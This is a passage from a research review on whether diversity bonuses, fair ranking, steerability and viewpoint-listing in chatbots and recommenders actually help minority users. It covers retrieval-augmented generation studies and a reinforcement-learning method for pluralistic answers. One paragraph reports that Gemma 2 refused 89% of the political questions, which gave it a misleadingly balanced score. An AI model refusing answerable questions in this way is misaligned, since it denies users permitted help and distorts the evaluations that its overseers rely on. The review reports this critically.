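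Search engines, shopping sites and many brainstorming tools show several candidates. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, give the example of a writer who wants many stories to pick the most interesting one from. Other products show one item, and Chen, Liang and colleagues mention Spotify's "Song of the Day" and Medium's daily "Must-Read" article. A chatbot also normally gives one answer, although a dissatisfied user can ask again. Under the 80/20 mix, a B user would need five attempts on average to get a suitable answer, and an A user 1.25. Users also have to recognise a suitable answer, which is easier with a recipe than with medical advice.

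The 67% depends on the B answer making up a fifth of the output. If standard training on an 80/20 split has cut that share to about one in a million, five samples will almost never contain the B answer.

Sampling answers independently is also an inefficient way to fill a list. Zhang and colleagues found that candidate answers drawn independently, even from several different models, varied too little to reveal people's differing values. To collect their own preference data, they used sets in which including one answer made similar answers less likely. In the example above, five candidates with no repeats would always include the B answer. So for a product that shows several answers, how the set is chosen can matter more than how random each answer is.

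### Which users see which items

Recommendation researchers have a way to check who receives what. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, compare the exposure that items actually get with a target, and do so at six levels. On the users' side, the comparison can cover individuals, groups or everybody at once. On the items' side, it can cover single items or groups of items. The group-to-group measure is

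$$\text{GG-F}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_d|\,|\mathcal{G}_u|}\sum_{D\in\mathcal{G}_d}\sum_{U\in\mathcal{G}_u}\big(p(D\mid U)-p^*(D\mid U)\big)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_d$ and $\mathcal{G}_u$ are the sets of item groups and user groups, $p(D\mid U)$ is the average exposure of the items in group $D$ to the users in group $U$, and $p^*(D\mid U)$ is the target. The best score is zero.

Their example is a job site with four candidates and four jobs, two that pay well and two that pay badly. Two of the candidates are men and two are women. Every job suits every candidate, and the site shows one job at a time, so ideally each candidate would see each job a quarter of the time. The table shows three of the possible arrangements if each candidate instead sees only two of the jobs, each half the time.

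| Arrangement | Gap for individual users and jobs | Gap in totals over all users | Group-to-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees one well-paid and one badly paid job, and all four jobs reach both sexes equally | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Men see the well-paid jobs, women the badly paid ones | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Everyone sees only the well-paid jobs | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Totals over all users don't show the problem in the second arrangement, because the men's surplus of well-paid jobs cancels out the women's shortage. The measure for individuals detects a problem in all three arrangements but gives them the same score. Only the group-to-group measure separates the first arrangement from the second.

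It also distinguishes between the last two policies for groups A and B. If exposure is the share of answers of each kind, and the target is for each group to see only answers it values, both policies have a gap of zero in total exposure. The random mix has a group-to-group gap of 0.34, mostly because B users see A answers 80% of the time, while the policy that gives each group its own answer has a group-to-group gap of zero.

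Whether sorting people by group hurts or helps them depends on whether the groups want the same things. On the job site everyone wants the same jobs, so sorting is harmful. Wu and colleagues warn of a system that mostly recommends Black-owned businesses to Black job seekers and white employers to white ones. With answers A and B the groups want different things, so sorting serves them better. Records of who saw what aren't enough to distinguish these cases. The difference is captured in the target, which somebody has to set based on what each group values.

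Wu and colleagues also tested how randomness affects film recommendations for 6,040 users, grouped by gender or age. As they made the rankings more random, disparity fell on all six measures, but the recommendations also became less relevant. No setting produced both low disparity and high relevance. Random variety narrows the gap between groups partly by giving people films they are less likely to want, much as the 80/20 mix gives group A more of what it doesn't prefer.

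### Drawing the groups

Measuring group-conditional utility requires defining groups, and a careless definition can by itself produce a gap in measured utility between them. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) uses 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the person seeking help rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5. It assigns users to the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were 4 or 5, and to the minority otherwise. The minority accounted for 18.6% of conversations.

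This minority is less satisfied by definition, so its low ratings are not evidence that the supporters neglected an unusual preference. Both groups gave high ratings to emotional responses, such as reflecting the user's feelings, more often than to practical ones, such as suggestions. The gap was larger in the minority (44% versus 33%) than in the majority (94% versus 91%). Some users in the minority may have had worse supporters or harder problems. A fairer test would define the groups by what people want before looking at how satisfied they are.

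Measuring each user separately avoids having to choose groups, but leaves little data on each person. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring method from chess, and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

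Some of this divergence is probably noise. The users sent an average of 59 different queries each, so a typical user saw each model only about six times. A few chance wins could reorder a user's ranking even if everyone had the same preferences. The large gap between two scoring methods applied to the same votes also suggests that the individual rankings are unstable. Comparing the rankings from two halves of each person's votes would show how much of the divergence is real.

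### Default collapse and steerability loss

A model can give each group its own answer only if its output responds to what users say they want. Dierking and colleagues studied how preference training affects this ability. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which instructions to take another perspective stop working. A collapsed default may be acceptable if steerability is intact. For example, a default of chicken does little harm to a vegan who can change it by writing one word, but under steerability loss the vegan would write the word and still get chicken.

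Their main experiments use the same everyday-decision questions as their reward-model tests. The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed, and each has one answer from either end of one of six cultural-value dimensions:

- accepting hierarchy or questioning it
- individualism or collectivism
- seeking certainty or tolerating uncertainty
- achievement or care and quality of life
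- long-term or short-term orientation
- indulgence or restraint.

One question, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which makes 12 training runs per model. For testing, they held out all the questions about work and family and a third of the rest.

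They ran three tests on these questions. In the default test, they ask the question without mentioning a perspective and count how often the model picks the side it was trained towards. In the steering test, they describe one side as a principle and tell the model to follow it, even if that contradicts its usual recommendation. In the recognition test, they give the same description but only ask the model which of the two answers expresses it. A question counts as steerable or recognised only if the model succeeds for both sides.

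Here are the results for Llama-3.1, along with a repeat on opinion-survey questions. The default figures before training are 50% because the two runs in each pair start from the same model and train towards opposite sides.

| Questions | Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday decisions | Default on trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
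| | Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| | Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Politics | Default on trained side | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| | Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion | Default on trained side | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| | Steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| | Recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |

On the everyday questions, steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training updates. The loss was just as severe on questions about work and family, although the training data contained neither topic. When steering failed, the model picked the trained side no matter which side the prompt requested.

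The default can also narrow while the model stays largely steerable. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with $\beta=2$. It fell below 25% with $\beta=0.05$, which is within the range that developers usually choose.

Multiple-choice answers make the damage look worse than it is in ordinary text. Dierking and colleagues also removed the answer options and had another language model rate free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully takes the requested side. When they asked Llama-3.1 to argue for the side opposed to its training, the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The trained model therefore still leaned towards the requested side, even though it almost never chose that side's option in the multiple-choice test. Most people use chatbots for free text, so the multiple-choice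 figure of 0.9% is a poor estimate of their experience.

The training signal was also extreme, because all of it pushed in one direction on a single dimension, while developers of real chatbots combine many aims. *Spectrum Tuning* compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks where a model must adapt to new information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. But on general tests of ability, it raised accuracy more often than it lowered it.

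The effect is in the same direction as the one Dierking and colleagues found, but often differs in size. For example, the three tuned models were only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than their base models at predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey. Learning from examples of a person's choices is also a different task from following an instruction.

### Training a model to recognise the other side

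Steering could fail because the model no longer identifies which answer fits the requested perspective, or because it identifies that answer but still gives the other one. The results on the everyday questions suggest the first explanation, since recognition fell along with steerability and steering rarely succeeded where recognition had failed.

Dierking and colleagues then took the fully trained Llama-3.1 models and fine-tuned them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition rose from 11% to 94% and steerability from 0.9% to 95%. By default, the models still took the trained side on 90% of questions. In free text, the average steering score over both sides rose to 6.63, above the original model's 6.28.

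Training can therefore serve minorities better while barely changing a diversity score. After recognition training, users who ask for the less favoured perspective usually get it, but the model's answers to neutral prompts are still heavily one-sided.

The result has several weaknesses. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so practice on one may help with the other without restoring any deeper ability. They also ran each setup only once. Seven of the 12 models gave the two answer letters together less than a fifth of the probability for the next word-piece, which makes the multiple-choice scores less reliable, though the other five models had the same average steerability, 95%. Recognition training also shifted some models' defaults, most of all in the model trained towards short-term values, which afterwards chose the short-term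 answer on only 35% of questions.

The political questions fit the explanation less well. They come from Pew Research Center surveys, and the two sides are the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. One-sided training raised recognition on these questions from 13% to 33%, while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Before that training, the model could be steered both ways on at least a third of the questions where it failed the recognition test. Recognition training still improved steering, so it may help even where lost recognition wasn't the cause.

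### Needs that users state, and needs they don't

The value of steerability depends on how often people say what they need. Let $s$ be the share of B's prompts that state the need, $c$ the chance of a suitable answer when they do, and $p$ the chance when they don't. Then

$$U_B=s\,c+(1-s)\,p.$$

A steerable model with a narrow default might have $c=0.95$ and $p=0$. A model that ignores what users say and answers from the 80/20 mix has $c=p=0.2$. For a B user who always states the need, the first model scores 0.95 and the second 0.2. If the user never states it, the scores are 0 and 0.2. The steerable model is better for group B when B users state the need in more than about 21% of their prompts. It also doesn't make answers worse for group A, whereas the random mix gives A users the wrong answer a fifth of the time.

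A model could be steerable and also use the 80/20 mix as its default. If half of B's prompts state the need, adding this default to the steerable model would raise B's utility from 0.475 to 0.575, but utility would fall from 1 to 0.8 for A users who say nothing about themselves.

Steerability can't help users when their prompts give no sign of what they need. People may leave out a need because they don't think of it, don't want to reveal their religion or health to a company, or don't know that it is relevant. Someone newly diagnosed with coeliac disease, who has to avoid gluten, may ask for a marinade without mentioning the diagnosis because they don't know that most soy sauce contains wheat.

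Software can try to infer the need from earlier conversations. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 simulated users who reveal their preferences only in passing, for instance in an email they want help with. Each multiple-choice question has four reasonable answers, but only one fits the user, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Six OpenAI models from 2025, including GPT-5, were right 48.9% of the time when the preference matched a stereotype of the user's background, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype.

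This kind of inference therefore works least well for people who are unusual within their own group. A vegan from a region known for its barbecue might keep getting brisket recipes because of where they live, despite what they have said about food. Such people are a minority both overall and within their group, and averaging results by region would hide how poorly they are served.

The figures come from simulated users, and newer methods do better overall. *PersonaMem-v2* also describes a small model that keeps a short written memory of each user and answers 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports a higher score of 62.9%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Both methods' scores are averages over all kinds of preference, so they don't show whether people who don't fit the stereotype gained as much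 as everyone else.

Guessing a user's group also has drawbacks. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models that inferred a user's race, gender, age or disability gave stereotyped answers, and notes that users may not know that a model has profiled them. A vegan who gets a wrong answer because the model guessed incorrectly has no obvious way to find out why.

Asking is more transparent. If a chatbot asks "Is there anything you don't eat?" before it suggests dinner, users will state many needs they would otherwise have left out, and this takes only one extra message. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation, but their success varies a lot between tasks. The model also has to ask the right question and apply the answer correctly. A new vegan who doesn't know that ghee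 is butter will answer "meat, eggs and dairy", and the model then has to leave out the ghee.

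## What happened to minorities when diversity or exposure was raised

Few researchers have raised diversity or exposure and then measured what anyone gained. The clearest experiment is on hiring, where gains are easy to count because an employer either picks a candidate or doesn't.

### Women on TaskRabbit lists

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, where people hire others for odd jobs. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates, one each for moving help, event staffing and shopping. Every list had seven men and three women and showed each candidate's number of completed jobs, share of positive reviews and reliability. Participants picked four candidates from each list in order of preference.

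The candidates appeared in one of three orders. The first was TaskRabbit's own, which put most of the women in the bottom half. The researchers had looked for such lists so that a fair ranking would differ from the original. The second order was random. The third came from Det-Greedy, a fair-ranking algorithm that fills the list from the top with the most relevant candidates available while keeping each group near a target share. The target for women was 42%, their share of TaskRabbit's workers, and the algorithm put women second, fourth and sixth on every list.

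The table gives women's share of the participants' choices. Since women were three of the ten candidates, choosing blindly would give them 30%.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit order | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four: TaskRabbit order | All four: random | All four: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
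| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

For moving jobs, fair ranking nearly tripled women's share of first choices but raised their share of all four choices by only 5.2 percentage points, or about one extra woman for every five lists. It mainly moved women up the participants' order of preference and did less to get additional women chosen. That matters to somebody who needs one mover and hires their first choice, but it would make little difference to a company that interviews all four.

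Random order achieved much of this without information about gender. For moving jobs, it produced about two thirds of the gain in first choices and three quarters of the gain in all four choices, but for event staffing it produced only a quarter of the gain in all four. So a good part of the women's disadvantage came from TaskRabbit's order. The random-order result is encouraging for diversity bonuses, which also lack information about groups. But the random order shuffled ten candidates whom TaskRabbit had already judged suitable, and three of them were women. A language model chooses among vastly more texts, and the minority's answer may be a tiny part of them.

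The gain also depended on the women's profiles. Sühr and colleagues used three sets of candidates and rotated them among the jobs. In one set, a woman had completed ten jobs, more than anybody else on the list, but TaskRabbit ranked her sixth. Fair ranking moved her to second, and women's share of first choices for moving jobs in that set rose from 25% to 61%. This set accounts for about 70% of the overall rise in first choices for moving jobs. In another set, most of the men had completed far more jobs than the women, and women's share rose from 5% to 12%.

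The pattern was different across all four choices. Women had little room to gain in the set with the well-qualified woman, because they already received more than 40% of the choices. The largest gain came in the third set, where nobody had completed more than two jobs and the women had completed none. Their share of the choices for moving jobs rose from 12% to 22%. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works best when the women's profiles resemble the men's.

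They also conclude that fair ranking works less well for jobs where employers prefer one gender, such as moving. The table supports this only for women's final share of all four choices, which was smaller for moving than for the other jobs. Fair ranking raised their share more for moving, because they started lower.

A second experiment gives better evidence about employers' preferences. The researchers kept every profile but swapped the genders, so that each list had three men and seven women. Under fair ranking, the three minority candidates received 30.9% of all choices for moving when they were men and 28.5% when they were women. For event staffing and shopping, their share was four to five percentage points higher when they were women. The same exposure therefore brought more choices to candidates of the gender that employers associate with the job. The effect is modest, and it didn't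 appear in first choices for moving, where women did slightly better than men.

Participants in this experiment earned 85 cents and made no real hires. They saw all ten candidates on one page without scrolling, so position probably mattered less than on a real site. In a sample of written explanations, about 12% of participants said they had tried to balance men and women, and some participants picked from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced people a chance. The researchers didn't ask whether employers were as happy with the candidates they chose from the fairer lists.

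### Film recommendations

With films, as with recipes, any benefit has to go to the person who receives the recommendation. In *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018) tested how more variety affects users. They used a version of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with 100,000 ratings of 1,700 films by about 1,000 users. A standard algorithm predicted how much each user would like each film and recommended the top five. A second algorithm then replaced some of these with films not yet recommended to anyone, as long as the user's predicted rating was high enough.

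The share of the catalogue that at least one user saw rose from 1.6%, or about 27 films, to 60.5%, or about 1,030. To measure the effect on users, Leonhardt and colleagues calculated how much of each user's original top five survived:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u)=\frac{|R(u)\cap R^{\mathrm{top}}(u)|}{k}.$$

Here $R(u)$ is the set of films the user finally sees, $R^{\mathrm{top}}(u)$ is the original top five, and $k$ is 5. The Gini coefficient of these values, a measure of inequality that is zero when every user has the same value, rose from 0.2% to 20.1%. For comparison, it would be about 21% if half the users kept all five films and the other half kept only two.

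The algorithm could have added this much variety with less inequality. Fitting about 1,000 new films into 5,000 recommendations takes one replacement per user on average. The coefficient would be zero if every user had lost exactly one film, and about 12% if the replacements had been assigned to users at random. The algorithm evidently concentrated them on some users. The two-page paper doesn't identify those users, and they may not have had unusual tastes.

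The measure also assumes the original five films were ideal, so it counts every replacement as a loss. That assumption is doubtful when the top-five lists for 1,000 people contain only 27 different films. Someone with unusual tastes might well prefer the replacement. A second measure, which compared predicted ratings instead of titles, rose only from 0.01% to 3.6%. This suggests that most replacements had predicted ratings nearly as high as those of the original films.

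A later MovieLens experiment found a much smaller effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, scored how equally a recommender served men and women and tested several ways of changing its output. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Share of catalogue recommended | Equality between men and women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 0.730 | 0.856 | 0.298 |
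| More of the catalogue | 0.955 | 0.832 | 0.296 |
| More variety in each user's list | 0.793 | 0.857 | 0.272 |
| More exposure for unpopular films | 0.781 | 0.810 | 0.257 |
| Equality between men and women | 0.711 | 0.953 | 0.255 |

Recommending more of the catalogue slightly reduced equality and barely affected accuracy. The effect may be smaller because this recommender already covered 73% of the catalogue, so the algorithm had to change few recommendations. It may also be smaller because averages for men and women can hide large losses among individuals. None of the three methods that changed only the films' variety or exposure made the results noticeably more equal. The method that aimed at equality did, but it lost some accuracy.

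Gender is also a poor proxy for minority taste. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe earlier research that divided users by their interest in popular films. The least interested users got the recommendations that matched their tastes worst, because the recommender kept offering them popular films. Covering more of the catalogue could help these users, but only if they are the ones who get the rarer films.

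A method called calibrated recommendation addresses this directly. For each user, it chooses the list $R_u$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,f_{\mathrm{rec}}(R_u)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,q(R_u)\big),$$

where $f_{\mathrm{rec}}$ measures relevance, $p$ is the mix of genres in the user's history and $q(R_u)$ is the mix in the list. Somebody whose viewing is 90% action and 10% romance gets roughly that mix. The method rewards the variety that this user has shown an interest in, so it needs a viewing history, which a chatbot lacks when a new user asks for dinner ideas.

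### When the reader is a language model

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Exposure then has two stages, because the model reads the documents and the user reads only the answer.

In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2025) ran the first systematic test of fair ranking in RAG systems. They tested twelve systems, each pairing one of three search methods with one of four older Flan language models, on seven personalisation tasks in which the documents come from the user's own history. For each request, they drew 100 rankings at random and gave the model the top five documents from each. Documents with higher search scores were more likely to appear in the top five, and a setting controlled how much more likely.

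Nearly uniform random ranking made the answers worse in most cases, but milder randomness usually did no harm. On a text-generation task with news articles, all twelve systems did at least as well on average as with a fixed ranking, although only two of the gains were statistically significant. Randomness did no harm there partly because 31% of the documents improved the model's answer when given to it alone, so even a random draw often picked a useful one.

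Fairer retrieval also tended to spread the model's use of its sources more evenly, but it lowered the share of documents the model used at all. When most documents were only slightly useful, the model relied on the few best ones, and some of the fairness disappeared. Kim and Diaz measured fairness between individual documents, so their results don't show whether any group of people did better.

Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, studied groups, using 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them of women. The prompts asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for role models or influential people in a field, and the model received five biographies each time. Tikoo compared four ways of choosing them, with 80 trials each:

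| How the system chose biographies | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | People cited correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest search score first | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| At random, favouring high scores | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Aiming for equal numbers of men and women | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Aiming for equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Women's share of the answers closely followed their share of the retrieved biographies. The second row is the closest here to a general diversity reward, and it didn't help women at all. Random order helped them on TaskRabbit because it ignored the site's scores. Tikoo's random method still favoured high scores, and few of the high-scoring biographies were of women. An entropy bonus is more like Tikoo's method, since the most likely answers remain the most likely.

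The close match between retrieval and answers is to be expected, because the prompt told the model to name only people from the biographies it had received. The last column measures whether the model cited people correctly, not whether a reader would find them inspiring or relevant. Citation accuracy fell from 86.5% to 61.0% under equal exposure. Aiming for equal numbers did not reduce accuracy, but it often put women lower on the list, so their exposure stayed well below half.

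### How far the answer follows the documents

A model that is already biased may not follow its documents so closely. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by controlling which group each retrieved document came from. They gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters two kinds of multiple-choice question. Political questions offered a liberal and a conservative answer, and occupation questions offered a man and a woman who both fitted. They scored the answers from −1 (always liberal or always male) to 1 (always conservative or always female).

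A simple formula predicted the results well in most settings:

$$R\approx\sum_{p=1}^{k}w_pE_p+L.$$

Here $R$ is the lean of the answers, $E_p$ is the average lean of the documents in position $p$, $w_p$ is that position's influence, and $L$ is roughly the model's own lean. If the documents are perfectly balanced, every $E_p$ is zero and the answers lean as far as the model does. Equal exposure in retrieval therefore leads to equal treatment in the answers only if the model itself has no lean.

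On the political questions, Llama 3.1 scored −0.72 without documents, meaning it chose the liberal answer 86% of the time. With three documents from a nearly balanced search, it scored −0.24, or 62%. Qwen 2.5 went from −0.80 to −0.47. The documents moved both models closer to balance, but both still chose the liberal answer more often.

On the occupation questions, retrieval had the opposite effect and shifted Llama's answers towards men. Llama was nearly balanced without documents, at −0.07, but with one or two documents it chose the woman only 10% of the time. The collection contained about three times as many men as women, and the search results skewed even further towards men.

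Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues then used the formula to choose documents that would bring the score close to zero, even if that meant giving one side more than half the exposure. This worked in most cases. For Llama with two documents, the political score went from −0.26 to −0.04, and relevance fell by less than 2% on a scale where the best available documents score 100%. The occupation score went from −0.80 to 0.02, but relevance fell by 11% because the collection had fewer good documents about women.

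A model can also get a balanced score without being useful. Gemma 2 had the most balanced score of the four models on the political questions without documents (−0.10) because it refused to answer 89% of them. Refusals count as zero, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Choosing the two answers equally often is a suitable target for these questions because the researchers wrote them so that neither answer was better, but it wouldn't suit a question on which one side has the facts wrong.

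### Whether a group's questions get better answers

Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, measured how good a model's answers were for different groups, rather than whether the groups appeared in them. They built three sets of Wikipedia articles, on cities, geography and military history, and had two models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, write an article from its title or a title from its article. They sorted the articles into four groups by popularity, then did the same by the age of the topic, the age of the article and the first letter of the title. They compared the groups on how closely the output matched the real text, scored from 0 to 100.

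Retrieval improved the average match in every set, but it often widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. When Gemma wrote geography articles, the gap between popularity groups was 8.3 points without retrieval and 16.8 to 20.8 with it. The results for titles were more mixed, and retrieval sharply narrowed some of the largest gaps. When Gemma wrote titles for military history, one of the search methods reduced one gap from 10.8 points to 1.6.

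Dehghan and McDonald also checked whether groups whose documents got more exposure got better answers to their own questions. Sometimes they did, and sometimes groups with less exposure got better answers. The researchers suggest that a group can gain a lot from a few documents if the model had little information about it beforehand. For example, a model that already has plenty of information about Paris gains less from another article about it than from its first article about a small town.

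The mixed result is hard to interpret because each correlation compares only four groups. With four groups in random order, the correlation would be at least 0.8 in size, positive or negative, a third of the time. Averaging over three search methods helps somewhat, but the methods share the same questions and groups.

The analysis also counts a group's exposure over all questions, including questions about other groups. Articles about little-known towns could gain exposure by appearing in searches about large cities, which wouldn't help people who ask about little-known towns. A better test would count only the exposure a group's documents get on questions about that group.

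Tikoo's results are therefore compatible with those of Dehghan and McDonald. In Tikoo's experiment, exposure and outcome were almost the same, because the model could name only people whose biographies it had received. Dehghan and McDonald measured accuracy, which also depends on what the model already knows and on whether the documents are useful for the question. Model size may also matter. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports that retrieval often worsens unfairness in small models (roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer), and Dehghan and McDonald's models had 8 and 9 billion. Tikoo made no comparison without retrieval, so we can't tell from these two studies how much size contributes.

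### When exposure became a benefit

Exposure helped most when it went to something as good as what it displaced, a condition that a diversity bonus does not guarantee. Employers readily chose the woman with ten completed jobs once they saw her near the top, and randomness did little harm to Kim and Diaz's systems when many of the documents were useful.

The audience also has to want what it sees. On a job site, employers have to be willing to hire the candidate, and the swapped lists suggest that their willingness varies with the job. For a chatbot, the receptive users are mostly members of the minority.

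Finally, greater exposure helps minorities only if the person or model receiving the results uses them. Participants who could choose four candidates often included a woman regardless of the order, so ranking women higher changed their first choice more than the full set. A language model may ignore a document or follow its own bias, and a user may not notice that a recipe is unsuitable.

These conditions compound. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 requests for a dinner recipe, 500 of them from vegans who don't mention their diet, and a diversity bonus raises the share of lentil curries from 1% to 5%. The model now suggests 400 more curries, but only 20 of them go to vegans. If a fifth of the curries contain ghee, the vegans get 16 more dinners they can eat.

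## Answers that list several viewpoints

A chatbot that can't tell who is asking can still serve several groups if a single answer contains something for each of them. This is the appeal of Overton pluralism, the aim of presenting every reasonable answer in one response. Sorensen and colleagues named it after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

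If a model varies its answers at random, most of its vegan recipes go to people who aren't vegan. Every vegan would get a vegan recipe if each answer included both a chicken recipe and a vegan one. This holds even if everyone gets the same two recipes, in which case a measure of diversity between answers would be zero. Lake and colleagues found that chat models give broader single answers, which suggests that post-training already moves models some way toward covering several options in one answer.

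The approach needs room for several answers, so it suits a question about school policy better than an app that shows one recipe a day. Its definition of a reasonable answer also leaves some minorities out. An answer qualifies if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide how large a swath must be, and a view that one person in a hundred holds may not qualify.

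### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani judge a list of viewpoints by two numbers. Let $H$ be the set of viewpoints that people hold on a question and $M$ the set that the model's response presents. Then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}.$$

Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that appear in the response, and validity is the share of the listed viewpoints that people hold.

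Suppose the people of a town hold five views on meat in school canteens. Some want to keep it so that families can choose, some want to serve it less often, and some want to drop it to help the climate. A smaller group wants to drop it for the animals' sake, and a few religious families want ritually slaughtered meat on the menu. A response that presents the first three views has 60% coverage and 100% validity. If the model then adds three views that nobody in the town holds, the list is twice as long and more varied, but coverage is still 60% because the two smallest groups' views are still missing, and validity drops to 50%.

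### Training a model to list viewpoints

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train small models to list several viewpoints without being asked. Their method, OP-GRPO, first fine-tunes a model on 16,000 example responses. Each example contains one-sentence viewpoints that begin "In the perspective of" and name a value or principle, followed by a summary for the reader. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's responses for coverage, uniqueness and format.

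To measure coverage, the software compares the listed viewpoints with a set of reference viewpoints for the same question. A sentence-embedding model, which Fu and colleagues tuned for this purpose, scores the similarity of every pair. A pair matches only if each sentence is the other's closest partner and their similarity is at least 0.70. The software then removes both sentences and looks for the next pair. Without this one-to-one rule, several versions of one popular argument could each count as a match. On questions with five reference viewpoints, dropping the rule cut the trained model's score from 54.6 to 39.4.

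The coverage reward rises in steps to a maximum of 1.5. Uniqueness, the share of listed viewpoints that remain after merging near-duplicates, adds a maximum of 0.3, and correct formatting adds a maximum of 0.2. The table applies these rules to the canteen example, assuming the references are the town's five views, the matching has no errors and the format is perfect.

| Response | Coverage | Validity | Total reward |
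|---|---|---|---|
| Three views that people hold | 60% | 100% | 1.7 |
| The same three and three invented ones | 60% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Four views that people hold | 80% | 100% | 2.0 |
| All five | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |

The reward doesn't penalize invented views, because it has no term for validity. Adding them can even raise the uniqueness score of a repetitive list, since the repetition becomes a smaller part of it. Fine-tuning on sensible examples probably does discourage inventions.

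The last two rows matter more for minorities. The coverage reward reaches its maximum at 80%, so a model that has matched four of five views gets no more reward for adding the fifth, and it can leave out whichever view is hardest to produce. Up to that point, however, every reference view counts equally, so matching the view of a few religious families adds as much reward as matching the most popular one. This is an advantage over methods that filter answers through a single reward model, where an unpopular answer may score too low to count.

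Fu and colleagues scored the results with a separate model that estimates how strongly a response implies the reference viewpoints, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B averaged 46.7 after training. Before training, it averaged 27.2 when prompted for several perspectives and 16.6 when not. GPT-5.4, a far larger model from OpenAI, averaged 39.2 when prompted for several perspectives.

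The comparison with prompting somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The prompt suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, but the references are mostly values, rights and duties, so a response with a good paragraph on history could score badly. The trained models, by contrast, had learned from thousands of references in the same style as those in the test.

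Fu and colleagues also varied the weight on uniqueness, the part of their reward closest to a diversity bonus. Without it, coverage stayed almost the same, but the responses kept getting longer as the model padded its lists. A small weight prevented this repetition. Weighting uniqueness as heavily as coverage raised the share of distinct viewpoints on five-reference questions from 97.7% to 99.0%, but lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7.

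### Where the reference viewpoints come from

Language models wrote the references that Fu and colleagues call human perspectives. The references come from ValuePrism, a dataset introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). To build it, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 about 31,000 situations that people had described and asked which values, rights and duties were relevant. Fu and colleagues removed duplicate viewpoints from about half of the situations and had another model write more where too few remained. People reviewed and edited the additions.

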